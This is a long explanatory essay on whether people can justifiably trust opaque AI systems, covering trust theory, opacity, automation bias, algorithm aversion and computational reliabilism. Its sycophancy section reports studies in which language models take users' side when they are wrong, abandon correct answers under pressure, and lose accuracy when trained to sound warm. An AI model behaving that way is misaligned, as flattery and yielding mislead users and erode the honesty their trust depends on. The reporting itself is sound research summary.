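# Trust in AI systems beyond human understanding, and whether audits and interpretability can ground it

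## What is trust in a machine, and when does a machine exceed our understanding?

Trust in artificial intelligence is people's willingness to depend on AI systems when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Researchers studied trust between people, and later trust in autopilots and factory controllers, long before chatbots existed. Current AI systems make the subject harder because nobody, including the people who build them, fully understands how they arrive at their outputs, and users cannot judge some of those outputs. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks where people still base beliefs on AI outputs, including diagnosing diseases, classifying objects in telescope data, proving theorems and asking chatbots everyday questions.

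Whether a system deserves trust and whether people trust it as much as it deserves are separate questions that are easily confused. The first is about the system, while the second is about the match between the system and its users. Doctors at a hospital may ignore an excellent diagnostic program or follow a poor one, so a survey of their confidence would not show whether the program was good.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

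An influential definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, whether or not the first can monitor or control the other party. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The definition distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but no employee will risk bringing any because they know they will be punished. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a manager will punish the colleague for any harm.

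Mayer and colleagues traced trust to what the trusting person believes about the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer with calculations but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive, as a mentor might feel toward a protégé. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Each can be present without the others. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not know the company can harm a protégé's career. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties whom the trusting person sees as acting with a will of their own, so applying it to machines requires further argument.

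Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, supplied much of that argument. They described a chain from beliefs about a system to attitude, then intention, then behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. (Mayer's "willingness" is closer to an intention, but both accounts keep trust distinct from the act.) Other factors also affect reliance, so an operator may trust an automatic controller and still not switch it on, because time is short or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Reliance means following, using or delegating to the system, whatever the person feels about it. A log of accepted recommendations therefore measures reliance, but it is weak evidence of trust if the users had no alternative.

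For machines, Lee and See replaced ability, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities of a trusted person, with performance, process and purpose respectively. Performance is what the automation does, including its record and its reliability. Process is how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, observe that ability carries over to software reasonably well, while benevolence and integrity are harder to apply to software that is not an agent. Under purpose, the good intentions belong to the designer, so the user trusts the machine partly on the strength of the designer's intentions. That is reasonable where the designer specified what the machine does, but less reasonable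 for systems that acquire their behaviour through training.

Trustworthiness is a system's actual fitness for a given task, whatever anyone believes about it. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, tie it to a "contract", an explicit or implicit commitment about the system's behaviour, such as accuracy on a certain kind of case, privacy, or equal treatment of different groups. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, so we can't judge whether a system is trustworthy until we specify the contract. Their example is a program that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern, so that it does better on one recognisable group of cases than on another, a user who knows the pattern can anticipate when the program is likely to be right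 and still has grounds for depending on it in those cases.

A person's reliance on a system can exceed the system's trustworthiness or fall short of it. Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong. In one of Lee and See's cases, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance is rejecting a system when it is right. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Calibrated reliance is following a system when, and only when, it is right.

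A person can also have the right amount of trust for the wrong reason. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a company builds an accurate model with an attractive interface, and a user trusts the model because of the interface. The model is trustworthy, but the user's trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change. Under this definition, researchers could estimate how much of people's trust is warranted by making the model better or worse and measuring how much their trust changes.

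Warranted trust can arise in two ways in this account. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user understands how the system actually reaches its decisions, and that process matches the user's prior idea of how such decisions should be made. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust also depends on how the system was evaluated, because a record on one kind of case supports trust only in similar cases. How far such a record can justify belief without any understanding of the mechanism is a large, separate question.

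### Trusting a machine, or only relying on it

Philosophers disagree about whether people can trust machines at all. The modern debate goes back to *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986), which argued that trusting people means relying on their good will. If someone poisons food on the shelves of the local shop, people may have to keep buying there, but they do so with suspicion, relying on the shop without trusting it. Trust also differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed, because they had relied on his habits and not on his good will.

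If that is right, a machine can break but cannot betray anyone, and "trusting" it is a loose term for relying on it. Later philosophers replaced good will with other conditions, some because a patient may trust a doctor purely for the doctor's professionalism. But most still required the trusted party to be an agent of some kind. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, summarize this tradition as holding that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as commitment, responsibility or good will. In a 1996 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, the philosopher Karen Jones held that people can rely on machinery but that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Her wording excludes machines because they lack a will, not because they are artificial, so an AI system that counted as an agent could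 be trusted.

Durán and Pozzi's survey shows that those who defend the idea of trusting AI do so on different grounds. Some philosophers attribute a minimal agency to AI systems. Others hold that trusting a system ultimately means trusting its designers. A third group removes the moral element from trust and treats it as reliance without monitoring.

Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives the most developed alternative. For Nguyen, trusting something means having an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. This attitude combines a disposition to accept that the thing will perform with a second disposition to deflect questions about the first. An experienced climber who gives the rope no thought trusts it in this sense, while a nervous beginner halfway up the wall relies on it just as heavily without yet trusting it. Nguyen makes the same point with a car accident,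 after which he relied on other drivers as much as before and rated their good will no lower, but could no longer put their reliability out of his mind.

Nguyen accepts Baier's use of betrayal as the test for trust. People speak of being betrayed by the ground after an earthquake, or by their own memory, and he thinks the word is apt because they had made these things part of their own functioning. He rejects the view that such trust is really trust in a manufacturer. A climber with an old rope, he argues, wants to know about this rope after its particular history of use, and the manufacturer's intentions do not settle that. He adds that the makers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how their systems work internally. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust alongside trust in agents, not as a replacement for other accounts.

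Much of this dispute is about which attitude should be called trust. Settling it would not show whether a given system will perform, but it does bear on what can go wrong. A user who expects good will from a program may stop looking for failures that good will would have prevented in a human adviser. A user with Nguyen's unquestioning attitude has, by definition, stopped checking. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper on AI and trust, accepts that people can trust AI in Nguyen's sense and recommends pairing that attitude with vigilance, meaning a readiness to suspend it when signs of malfunction appear. This advice works better for a rope, which frays visibly, than for an answer that looks the same to the user whether it is right or wrong.

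### Why the makers of a neural network do not know its mechanisms

Most prominent AI systems today, chatbots included, are neural networks. A neural network is a very long piece of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit takes in some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a number of its own, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b)$$

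The multipliers $w$ and the constant $b$ are the network's weights (engineers often call $b$ a bias), and they normally stay fixed once training ends. The result $a$ is an activation, which changes with the input. The units form layers, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next. In a language model, the last layer produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next.

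Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Developers start from random ones, feed the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next word held back, and express the error of its output as a single number, the loss $L$. Calculus gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight, and the training program then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

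$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The program repeats this over a huge number of examples. Chatbot developers then train the model further with other signals, such as people's ratings of its answers or automatic checks of its solutions.

Developers know the layout of the network, the training procedure and the value of every weight, but they lack an account of why these weights produce these answers. A programmer who writes tax software codes each rule and can find the line behind a wrong bill, but a network has no such line. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, and nothing in the procedure forces the resulting arithmetic into steps that a person would recognise. Large models have billions of weights or more, a single concept may be spread over many activations, and a single activation may play a part in many concepts.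 Beisbart notes that computer scientists struggle to explain why an AI application gives a certain output for a given input, and why some models do so well on new data.

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text one fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, so the chain of thought can affect the answer. It can also look like an explanation of how the model reached that answer, but it is an output rather than a record of the activations. Researchers therefore have to test how faithfully it describes the computation behind the answer.

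### Opacity

A system is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know its relevant workings. The standard definition comes from work on computer simulations in science. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those steps.

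The plain version of opacity is a weak condition. A car engine is opaque to most drivers but not to a mechanic, and it stops being opaque to a driver who takes a course. Humphreys applied the much stronger essential version to simulations because their computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. The same is true of the arithmetic in a large neural network. Whether the network is therefore essentially opaque depends on which steps count as relevant. If justifying an answer requires following every multiplication, no human will ever manage it. If a coarser description is enough, as it is when an engineer vouches for a bridge without tracking its atoms, the opacity may be temporary. Humphreys left room for this, since he allowed that relevance varies with the kind of process, and that one mathematician may need a step in a proof that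 another finds too trivial to include.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and states keep some systems secret. Other systems are opaque because most people lack the skill to read code. Machine-learning systems can remain opaque even to skilled people with full access, because of their scale and the way they work. One person can face all three at once. Someone refused a loan may have no right to see the bank's model, no training to read it, and no access to an engineer who could trace the decision through it. The distinction matters mostly because the sources need different remedies. A disclosure law addresses secrecy and an expert adviser makes up for missing skill, but neither helps much with scale, which requires research.

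### Two gaps in understanding

Opacity concerns the route to an answer. People may also be unable to judge the answer itself, and this is a separate gap.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, the molecules that carry out much of the work in cells. No biologist can follow its computation from input to prediction, but a laboratory can check a prediction by determining the protein's structure experimentally. AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and Beisbart reports that comparisons with data indicate high accuracy for a large fraction of them. People can therefore judge its predictions without understanding how it makes them, at least for proteins whose structures have been measured.

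Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to put the next thirty years of energy investment into nuclear reactors or into storage for wind and solar power. The system may give clear reasons, and officials may understand every sentence without being able to tell whether it has weighed the considerations correctly. They will find out whether the advice was good only years later, if at all. The country will have followed only one of the two paths, so nobody will see how the other would have turned out, and a good decision can still end badly because of a war or a price shock. Officials also can't easily rely on the system's past record, because few earlier decisions resemble this one and the results of most of those are not yet known.

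A person can also understand how a machine works and still be unable to judge its decisions. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a small decision tree, a program that amounts to a short list of if-then questions, applied to a task that requires expert knowledge. A layperson can read the whole program without knowing whether those are the right questions to ask.

The two gaps obstruct different routes to warranted trust. Because of the gap in mechanism, people can't see the system's reasoning, as intrinsic trust requires. Extrinsic trust depends on a record of performance, which no one can build without being able to mark the system's answers. Where both gaps are wide, a person may still trust the system a great deal, but it is hard to see how its trustworthiness could cause that trust, except indirectly, through something such as tests on easier tasks or the work of people who have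 examined the system. Humphreys called a broader version of this problem the "anthropocentric predicament", the question of how humans can understand and evaluate methods that transcend their own abilities.

Interpretability, explanation and auditability are possible remedies, but the terms are easy to confuse. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation in terms people can understand. Its practitioners study weights and activations, and usually write for other researchers. An explanation is an account, presented to a user by a developer or the system itself, of why the system gave a particular output. It may draw on interpretability research, or it may be a plausible story with no connection to the computation. Auditability is a property of a system and its developer together that lets an independent party check claims about them, through access to the model, its test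 results or the company's records. It requires outside access even when a system's internals are perfectly readable, but it does not require anyone to understand those internals, because outsiders can run their own tests on the system.

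## What makes people trust a system they do not understand?

People who can neither follow a system's reasoning nor check its answers still judge it by their past experience with it, their beliefs about computers and the way its answers sound. Psychologists have measured how much these cues raise or lower trust. A cue is a good basis for trust only if it would change when the system became less reliable, and several influential cues don't meet this condition.

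### Trust learned from use

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 experiments in which 19,774 participants worked with automated advice. They distinguish a person's general readiness to trust machines from situational trust, which depends on the task, and learned trust, which builds up over repeated use. The system's reliability has the most influence. Trust grows while the system works and can fall sharply after a failure, especially the first. Visible failures are directly linked to trustworthiness, because a worse system normally produces more of them.

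However, trust is only loosely linked to how well a system performs. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Duan and colleagues found that people tend to carry trust from one AI system over to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues. People can therefore come to trust a tool because a different, more accurate one worked well.

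A user's experience with a system is also a small sample. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence would justify. They argue that repeated satisfactory use raises reliance, and that fluency, speed and convenience take the place of checking. Severe failures may be too rare to bring reliance back down, so people may first notice the gap in a case with serious consequences.

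Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every thousand uses. Someone who uses it a hundred times has about a 90% chance ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.905$) of never meeting one, in which case their experience will be the same as if the system never made such mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci present their paper as a perspective, with no new data or estimate of how common the problem is. Their graph of reliance diverging from the warranted level is a sketch of the idea, so the size of the debt in any real workplace is still unknown.

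### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Calibration debt comes from errors that users do not see, but users may overreact to the errors they do see. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could bet on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. In the first, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and used application files to predict how well real business students had done. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

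Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose its forecasts over a human's, although the model would have earned them more on average ($1.78 against $1.38). The result held in all four studies that varied what people saw. In two of them, forecasters ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and the humans' average error was nearly double the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one study that difference was not statistically significant.

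Confidence ratings help to explain the choice. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the first study's control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Confidence in one's own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own errors, which was not a significant difference. The model did make mistakes, so participants were responding to real evidence. But the size of its mistakes relative to their own was what mattered for their bonus, and most of those who saw both had seen the model make smaller ones.

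Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. The main measure was how far people moved towards the advice:

$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

The weight a person gives to advice runs from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted outright). In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph, and all received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164). Those who thought an algorithm had produced the figure gave it a weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The pattern was similar for predictions of song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to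 predict the attraction result, the researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

Participants gave identical advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, although that label is weak evidence of whether a particular piece of advice is good. They still did not rely on it too much. In a further experiment, participants learned that the algorithm had averaged the estimates of 314 people. The most accurate policy was to adopt its figure outright, but they moved their own estimates only about a third of the way toward it. Seventy US national security professionals gave all advice little weight, and with algorithmic advice they forecast less accurately than lay people did.

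The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm err, and Dietvorst's control groups, who had not either, preferred the model or were indifferent. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is people's attachment to their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task with 403 people, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves.

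Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues made a broader attempt at reconciliation in their meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025). They pooled 163 studies, with more than 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025). People preferred AI when they thought both that it was more capable than humans at the task and that the task didn't require personal treatment. Otherwise, they preferred a human. They tended to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, and resisted it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

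Perceived capability can track a system's reliability if people's perceptions are accurate. The wish for personal treatment tracks reliability only when the case has features that the system ignores. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) notes that patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system identifies skin cancer more accurately. In the meta-analysis, people also responded more favorably to physical robots than to software, though having a body is not evidence of accuracy.

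Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reached a similar conclusion about context from 440 measured effects and 76,142 participants. On average, consumers were slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They describe this aversion as changing rapidly and often an artifact of how researchers study it. Because the average shifts with the task and the method, it is a poor predictor of how people will treat any particular system.

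### Agreement, warmth and confidence

In many of these experiments, participants saw only a number labeled as coming from an algorithm. A chatbot also has a conversational manner, and users can respond to it even when they cannot judge the content of the answers. Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users and flatter them, is the aspect of that manner researchers have studied most closely.

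Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Some requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

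Cheng and colleagues then measured the effect on users. In one experiment, 804 people read about such a quarrel and then saw a reply that either sided with the writer or matched the forum's verdict. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to be either agreeable or not. In both experiments, people rated the quality of the agreeing system's answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves as more in the right, by 62% in the reading experiment and 25% in the live chats, and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

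In the reading experiment, people placed more trust in the system whose advice went against the consensus. The live chats had no outside verdict to compare with. The reading experiment also varied whether the replies sounded human-like or machine-like, and agreement swayed readers' judgment in both styles.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared trust and reliability more directly. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different standing instructions. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user offered a good reason to change, and a "hard-sycophantic" version to put agreement ahead of accuracy. A softer version was told to be supportive but could still point out mistakes, and a baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate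 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7%.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. Another 198 people used one for feedback on their emails. Participants rated the objective version less trustworthy than the baseline, and less respectful and satisfying than all the others. Their ratings of the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the baseline. Yet in an earlier international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, when people were asked what they wanted from AI, they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

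Participants could judge only how each version treated them, because neither task let them see which version kept its correct answers under pressure. The ratings therefore do not show that people dislike accuracy. With about fifty people per version in each study, a modest difference in trust between the baseline and the sycophantic versions could also have gone undetected. But a gap of about 50 percentage points in accuracy under pressure had no detectable effect on trust, as one would expect if people were judging by manner.

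Flattery does have limits. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) graded replies from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Participants could tell supportive replies from excessive ones, and in most conditions they found the moderately supportive replies warmest. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who stopped believing its feedback after noticing that it would validate any position. But only about 1.29% of the discussions in that study raised this problem with trust. Users who notice blatant flattery may still miss a milder bias in their favour.

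Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations in a warmer style meant to preserve the content, then trained five models on them. On questions with verifiable answers, the warmer models were wrong more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

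Retraining can itself damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the decline. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem. The models date from 2024, and the experiments measured accuracy, not users' trust. But Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions, so by that definition the training made the models seem better intentioned while making their answers worse.

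Confident wording can mislead in a similar way. Human advisers often hesitate when they are unsure, and listeners can take that into account. When a system phrases every answer with the same confidence, users can't tell from its tone which answers are sound. In a study by Gaube and colleagues that Romeo and Conti review, doctors received AI advice with no sign of uncertainty, which may have made the less expert doctors more likely to trust it too much. Keding and Meissner studied 150 senior executives making research investment decisions. AI advice improved the decisions, but the executives also overestimated the system's reliability because its advice seemed objective.

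### Automation bias and reliance without trust

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's recommendation over one's own judgment, even when better information contradicts the recommendation. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Experts can make both kinds of error. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI-generated scores for mammograms. When the scores were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

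Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that trust is central to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, but does not account for it alone. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust explained at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. Much of the rest may depend on the work itself. The harder a recommendation is to check, and the more mental effort the rest of the job takes, the more likely people are to let an error through, so an overworked clinician can accept a bad recommendation without particularly trusting the software. Cao and colleagues found that the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision. Agudo and colleagues found that people who saw the system's assessment before forming their own were more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

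People's knowledge of AI also affects their trust, but not linearly. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 participants, those with the least background in AI tended to avoid its advice, those with a moderate amount relied on it too much, and those with the most came closest to relying on it appropriately. A little knowledge seems to have made people overconfident in their understanding.

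Three of the 35 studies found no general automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts and found them more willing to follow a negative recommendation when it matched an ethnic stereotype. Selten and colleagues likewise found that police officers tended to accept recommendations that agreed with their own judgment. Romeo and Conti reply that such confirmation bias cannot explain why people follow wrong advice from a system they have expressed doubts about.

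The studies in Romeo and Conti's review most often measured automation bias by whether people agreed with a wrong recommendation, but some who agreed might have made the same mistake unaided. Romeo and Conti also selected studies that set out to examine overreliance, so their review cannot show how often overreliance happens in ordinary use.

People's stated views of AI do not always match their behaviour. In a study by Gaube and colleagues that included 138 radiologists reading chest X-rays, the radiologists rated advice from AI as lower in quality than advice from humans but relied on it anyway. Dietvorst and colleagues found the opposite gap, since most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human. In their meta-analysis, Qin, Lu and colleagues also found that people were more favourable to AI in their stated attitudes than in their behaviour.

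People can place less trust in a system that gives them better results. Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people choosing substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some designs made participants think before accepting a suggestion, for example by asking for their own answer first. Participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs, but they trusted them less and preferred designs that took less effort.

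## Can a good track record justify trust on its own?

A systematic test record is better evidence than a user's impressions because it covers more cases and includes failures that users would miss. Some philosophers hold that such evidence can justify believing a system's output even if nobody knows how the system works. Others reply that someone must understand the system well enough to take responsibility for it. A clean record also has a statistical limit, since it rules out frequent failures far more easily than rare ones.

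### Computational reliabilism

The most developed case for relying on opaque systems draws on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. For example, people with good eyesight who see a cup on a table are justified in believing it is there, although few of them could explain how vision works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) and called the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a belief produced by a reliable computational process is justified, however opaque the process is.

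Their theory also asks for reasons, as Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, point out. For Goldman, a belief can be justified although nobody knows that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek want people to be able to show that it is, and they name four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check that a program computes what its designers intended and that its results match data
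- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods
- expert knowledge

None of these requires anyone to follow the computation from input to output.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, applied the theory to medicine and argued that transparency is a poor substitute for it. Suppose one program classifies skin lesions and a second describes how it did so, citing the mole's size, shape and colour. Only an accurate description gives a doctor reason to believe the diagnosis, and the second program is usually opaque too. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency moves the problem from one program to the other. They are right that an explanation needs evidence of its own, but that evidence may be available. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, notes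 that researchers can hide the features an explanation highlights and see whether the classifier's performance drops.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a system's reliability may justify a doctor in believing its diagnosis, but that the doctor still has to work out with the patient what to do about it.

A high score alone does not satisfy computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe a person to be a criminal because the network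 classified them as one. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network was not connected to any accepted knowledge about them. The score measured how well the network reproduced the labels in one collection of photographs, and could not show that facial features have anything to do with crime.

Durán therefore looks for three types of indicators: technical performance, including accuracy; whether the program builds in sound scientific concepts and theories; and whether it has stood up to debate and replication in the relevant communities. He defines reliability as a propensity, meaning what the system would usually do over an appropriate range of cases. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but it is not the same thing, and it is rarely the only evidence needed. Durán leaves open how to weigh indicators that conflict, so two careful assessors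 could disagree about whether the same system is reliable enough.

Schmidt and Blatt add that the answer depends on who is using the system. Their example is KIARA, a German project developing robots that help emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map covers radiation from solid objects, so a police officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory. Because the same output can lead one person to true beliefs and another to false ones, Schmidt and Blatt assess the reliability of the person and the system together.

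Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required reliability rises with the stakes. Someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays can rely on that memory if a mistake would mean a small fine, but should check the opening hours if a mistake would be disastrous. Most users cannot make this assessment for an AI system, so Schmidt and Blatt want certifying institutions to test both the systems and their users' training against recognised standards. These certifiers would need a "construction model" that lists the main components, the important design choices, the problems developers foresee and what they have done about them. This approach therefore still requires some transparency, because certifiers have to know where errors are likely to arise.

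### Trust without an explanation

Computational reliabilism is about belief, but Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, asks whether people can also reasonably trust a system that nobody can explain, and argues that it depends on the kind of trust. If trusting someone means counting on their good will, it makes sense to want to know why they act as they do. Baron thinks this kind of trust is inappropriate for AI, and that the appropriate kinds do not require explanations. One of these is the unquestioning attitude that Nguyen described climbers having toward their ropes.

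In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), a radio interview on Philosopher's Zone, Baron imagined finding an alien device in a field that turns out to be very good at suggesting recipes. He said that after enough good meals it would be reasonable to rely on the device, even if it were impossible in principle to explain how it works. Explanations make reliance easier, in his view, but evidence of good performance over time is enough. Ning Fan rejected this in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), arguing that opacity makes these systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson replied in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025) that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows, provided that the evidence from past performance is sound.

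The alien device example is persuasive partly because recipes are easy to judge. The cook finds out the same evening whether the suggestion was good, and a bad one only ruins a meal. So a track record builds up quickly, and rare failures hardly matter. The example gives much less support for trusting a system whose advice takes decades to check or whose rare failures kill people.

### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

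In science, the objection to relying on a track record concerns responsibility more than explanation. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the fact that most research is done by teams in which no member can check everything. Scientists therefore have to trust their colleagues to be honest and careful, and they support this trust with training, peer review and records that others can examine later. The same applies to instruments. A biologist who does not understand a microscope trusts the people who designed and built it, because they understand it and can answer for it.

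Koskinen argues that opaque AI breaks this chain. Nobody fully understands how a neural network sorts a set of images, so nobody can take informed responsibility for the choices built into the sorting, some of which may involve value judgments. She agrees that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but she objects that they treat trust and reliance as the same thing and leave out responsibility.

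Peters (2024) replies in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that Koskinen demands too much. Researchers do not have full access to their own thinking either, so if responsibility required complete understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for a conclusion. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, even if they don't know exactly what the child was thinking. Peters would require only that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He also worries that Koskinen's standard would let companies use opacity as an excuse whenever their products failed.

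Koskinen answered in 2024 that developers can be morally and legally responsible for a tool even if they cannot explain and defend its individual classifications, which scientists must be able to do. She said scientists can publish everything others need to evaluate a conclusion. Peters responded with the example of a radiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The radiologist can point to the relevant features, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, but she cannot list everything that influenced her judgment. Peters thinks explanation tools can provide similar reasons for an AI system's output, and that trust can come in degrees.

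Human thinking is opaque too, as Peters points out, but scientific institutions have had a long time to learn how people go wrong. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues (2018) printed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers classify almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Radiologists don't make mistakes like that, and peer review did not develop to catch them, so checks that work for human judgment may need to change before they work for AI.

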